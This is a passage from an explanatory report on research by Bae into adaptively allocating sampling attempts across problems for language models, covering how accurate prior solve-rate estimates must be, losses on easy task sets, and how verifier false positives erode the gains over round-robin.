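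Bae then added noise to the past results to see how accurate they had to be. The gain was 12.2 points when the past results had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true solve rates. It fell to 4.2 points at a correlation of 0.67 and 0.6 points at 0.42. At 0.29, the method did worse than round-robin.

Difficulty estimates that took little compute were barely accurate enough to help. Gemini and Claude rated the problems from the problem text alone, but their ratings had correlations of only 0.36 to 0.40 with the Pythia models' solve rates, and using them added at most 1.7 points. Strong models can apparently judge which problems other strong models find hard, but not which ones a weak model will fail. Drawing 16 samples per problem from a smaller model did worse, losing 1.7 to 4.2 points once Bae counted the compute used for sampling.

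Even fairly good information about which problems a model can solve may lower the solve rate on easy tasks. Round-robin solved 91.0% of one set of problems with a small Qwen model. Using a larger model's past results to allocate attempts lowered this by 4.2 points, even though those results had a correlation of 0.77 with the true solve rates. The few unsolved problems were hard, and the method withheld attempts from them because they seemed very unlikely to be solved. Giving the past results less weight reduced or removed the loss.

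False positives can also erase nearly all of the gain. With Pythia-1.4B, the gain fell from 11.1 points with a perfect verifier to 6.7 when the verifier accepted 2% of wrong answers and 0.6 when it accepted 5%. At 5%, a problem the model can't solve has a 56% chance of producing an accepted wrong answer within 16 attempts. Once that happens, round-robin also stops attempting the problem, so knowing which problems are hopeless adds little. Most of the reward models that Bae examined could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones on hard problems, so adapting the number of attempts is safest where tests, proof checkers or answer keys check the answers.
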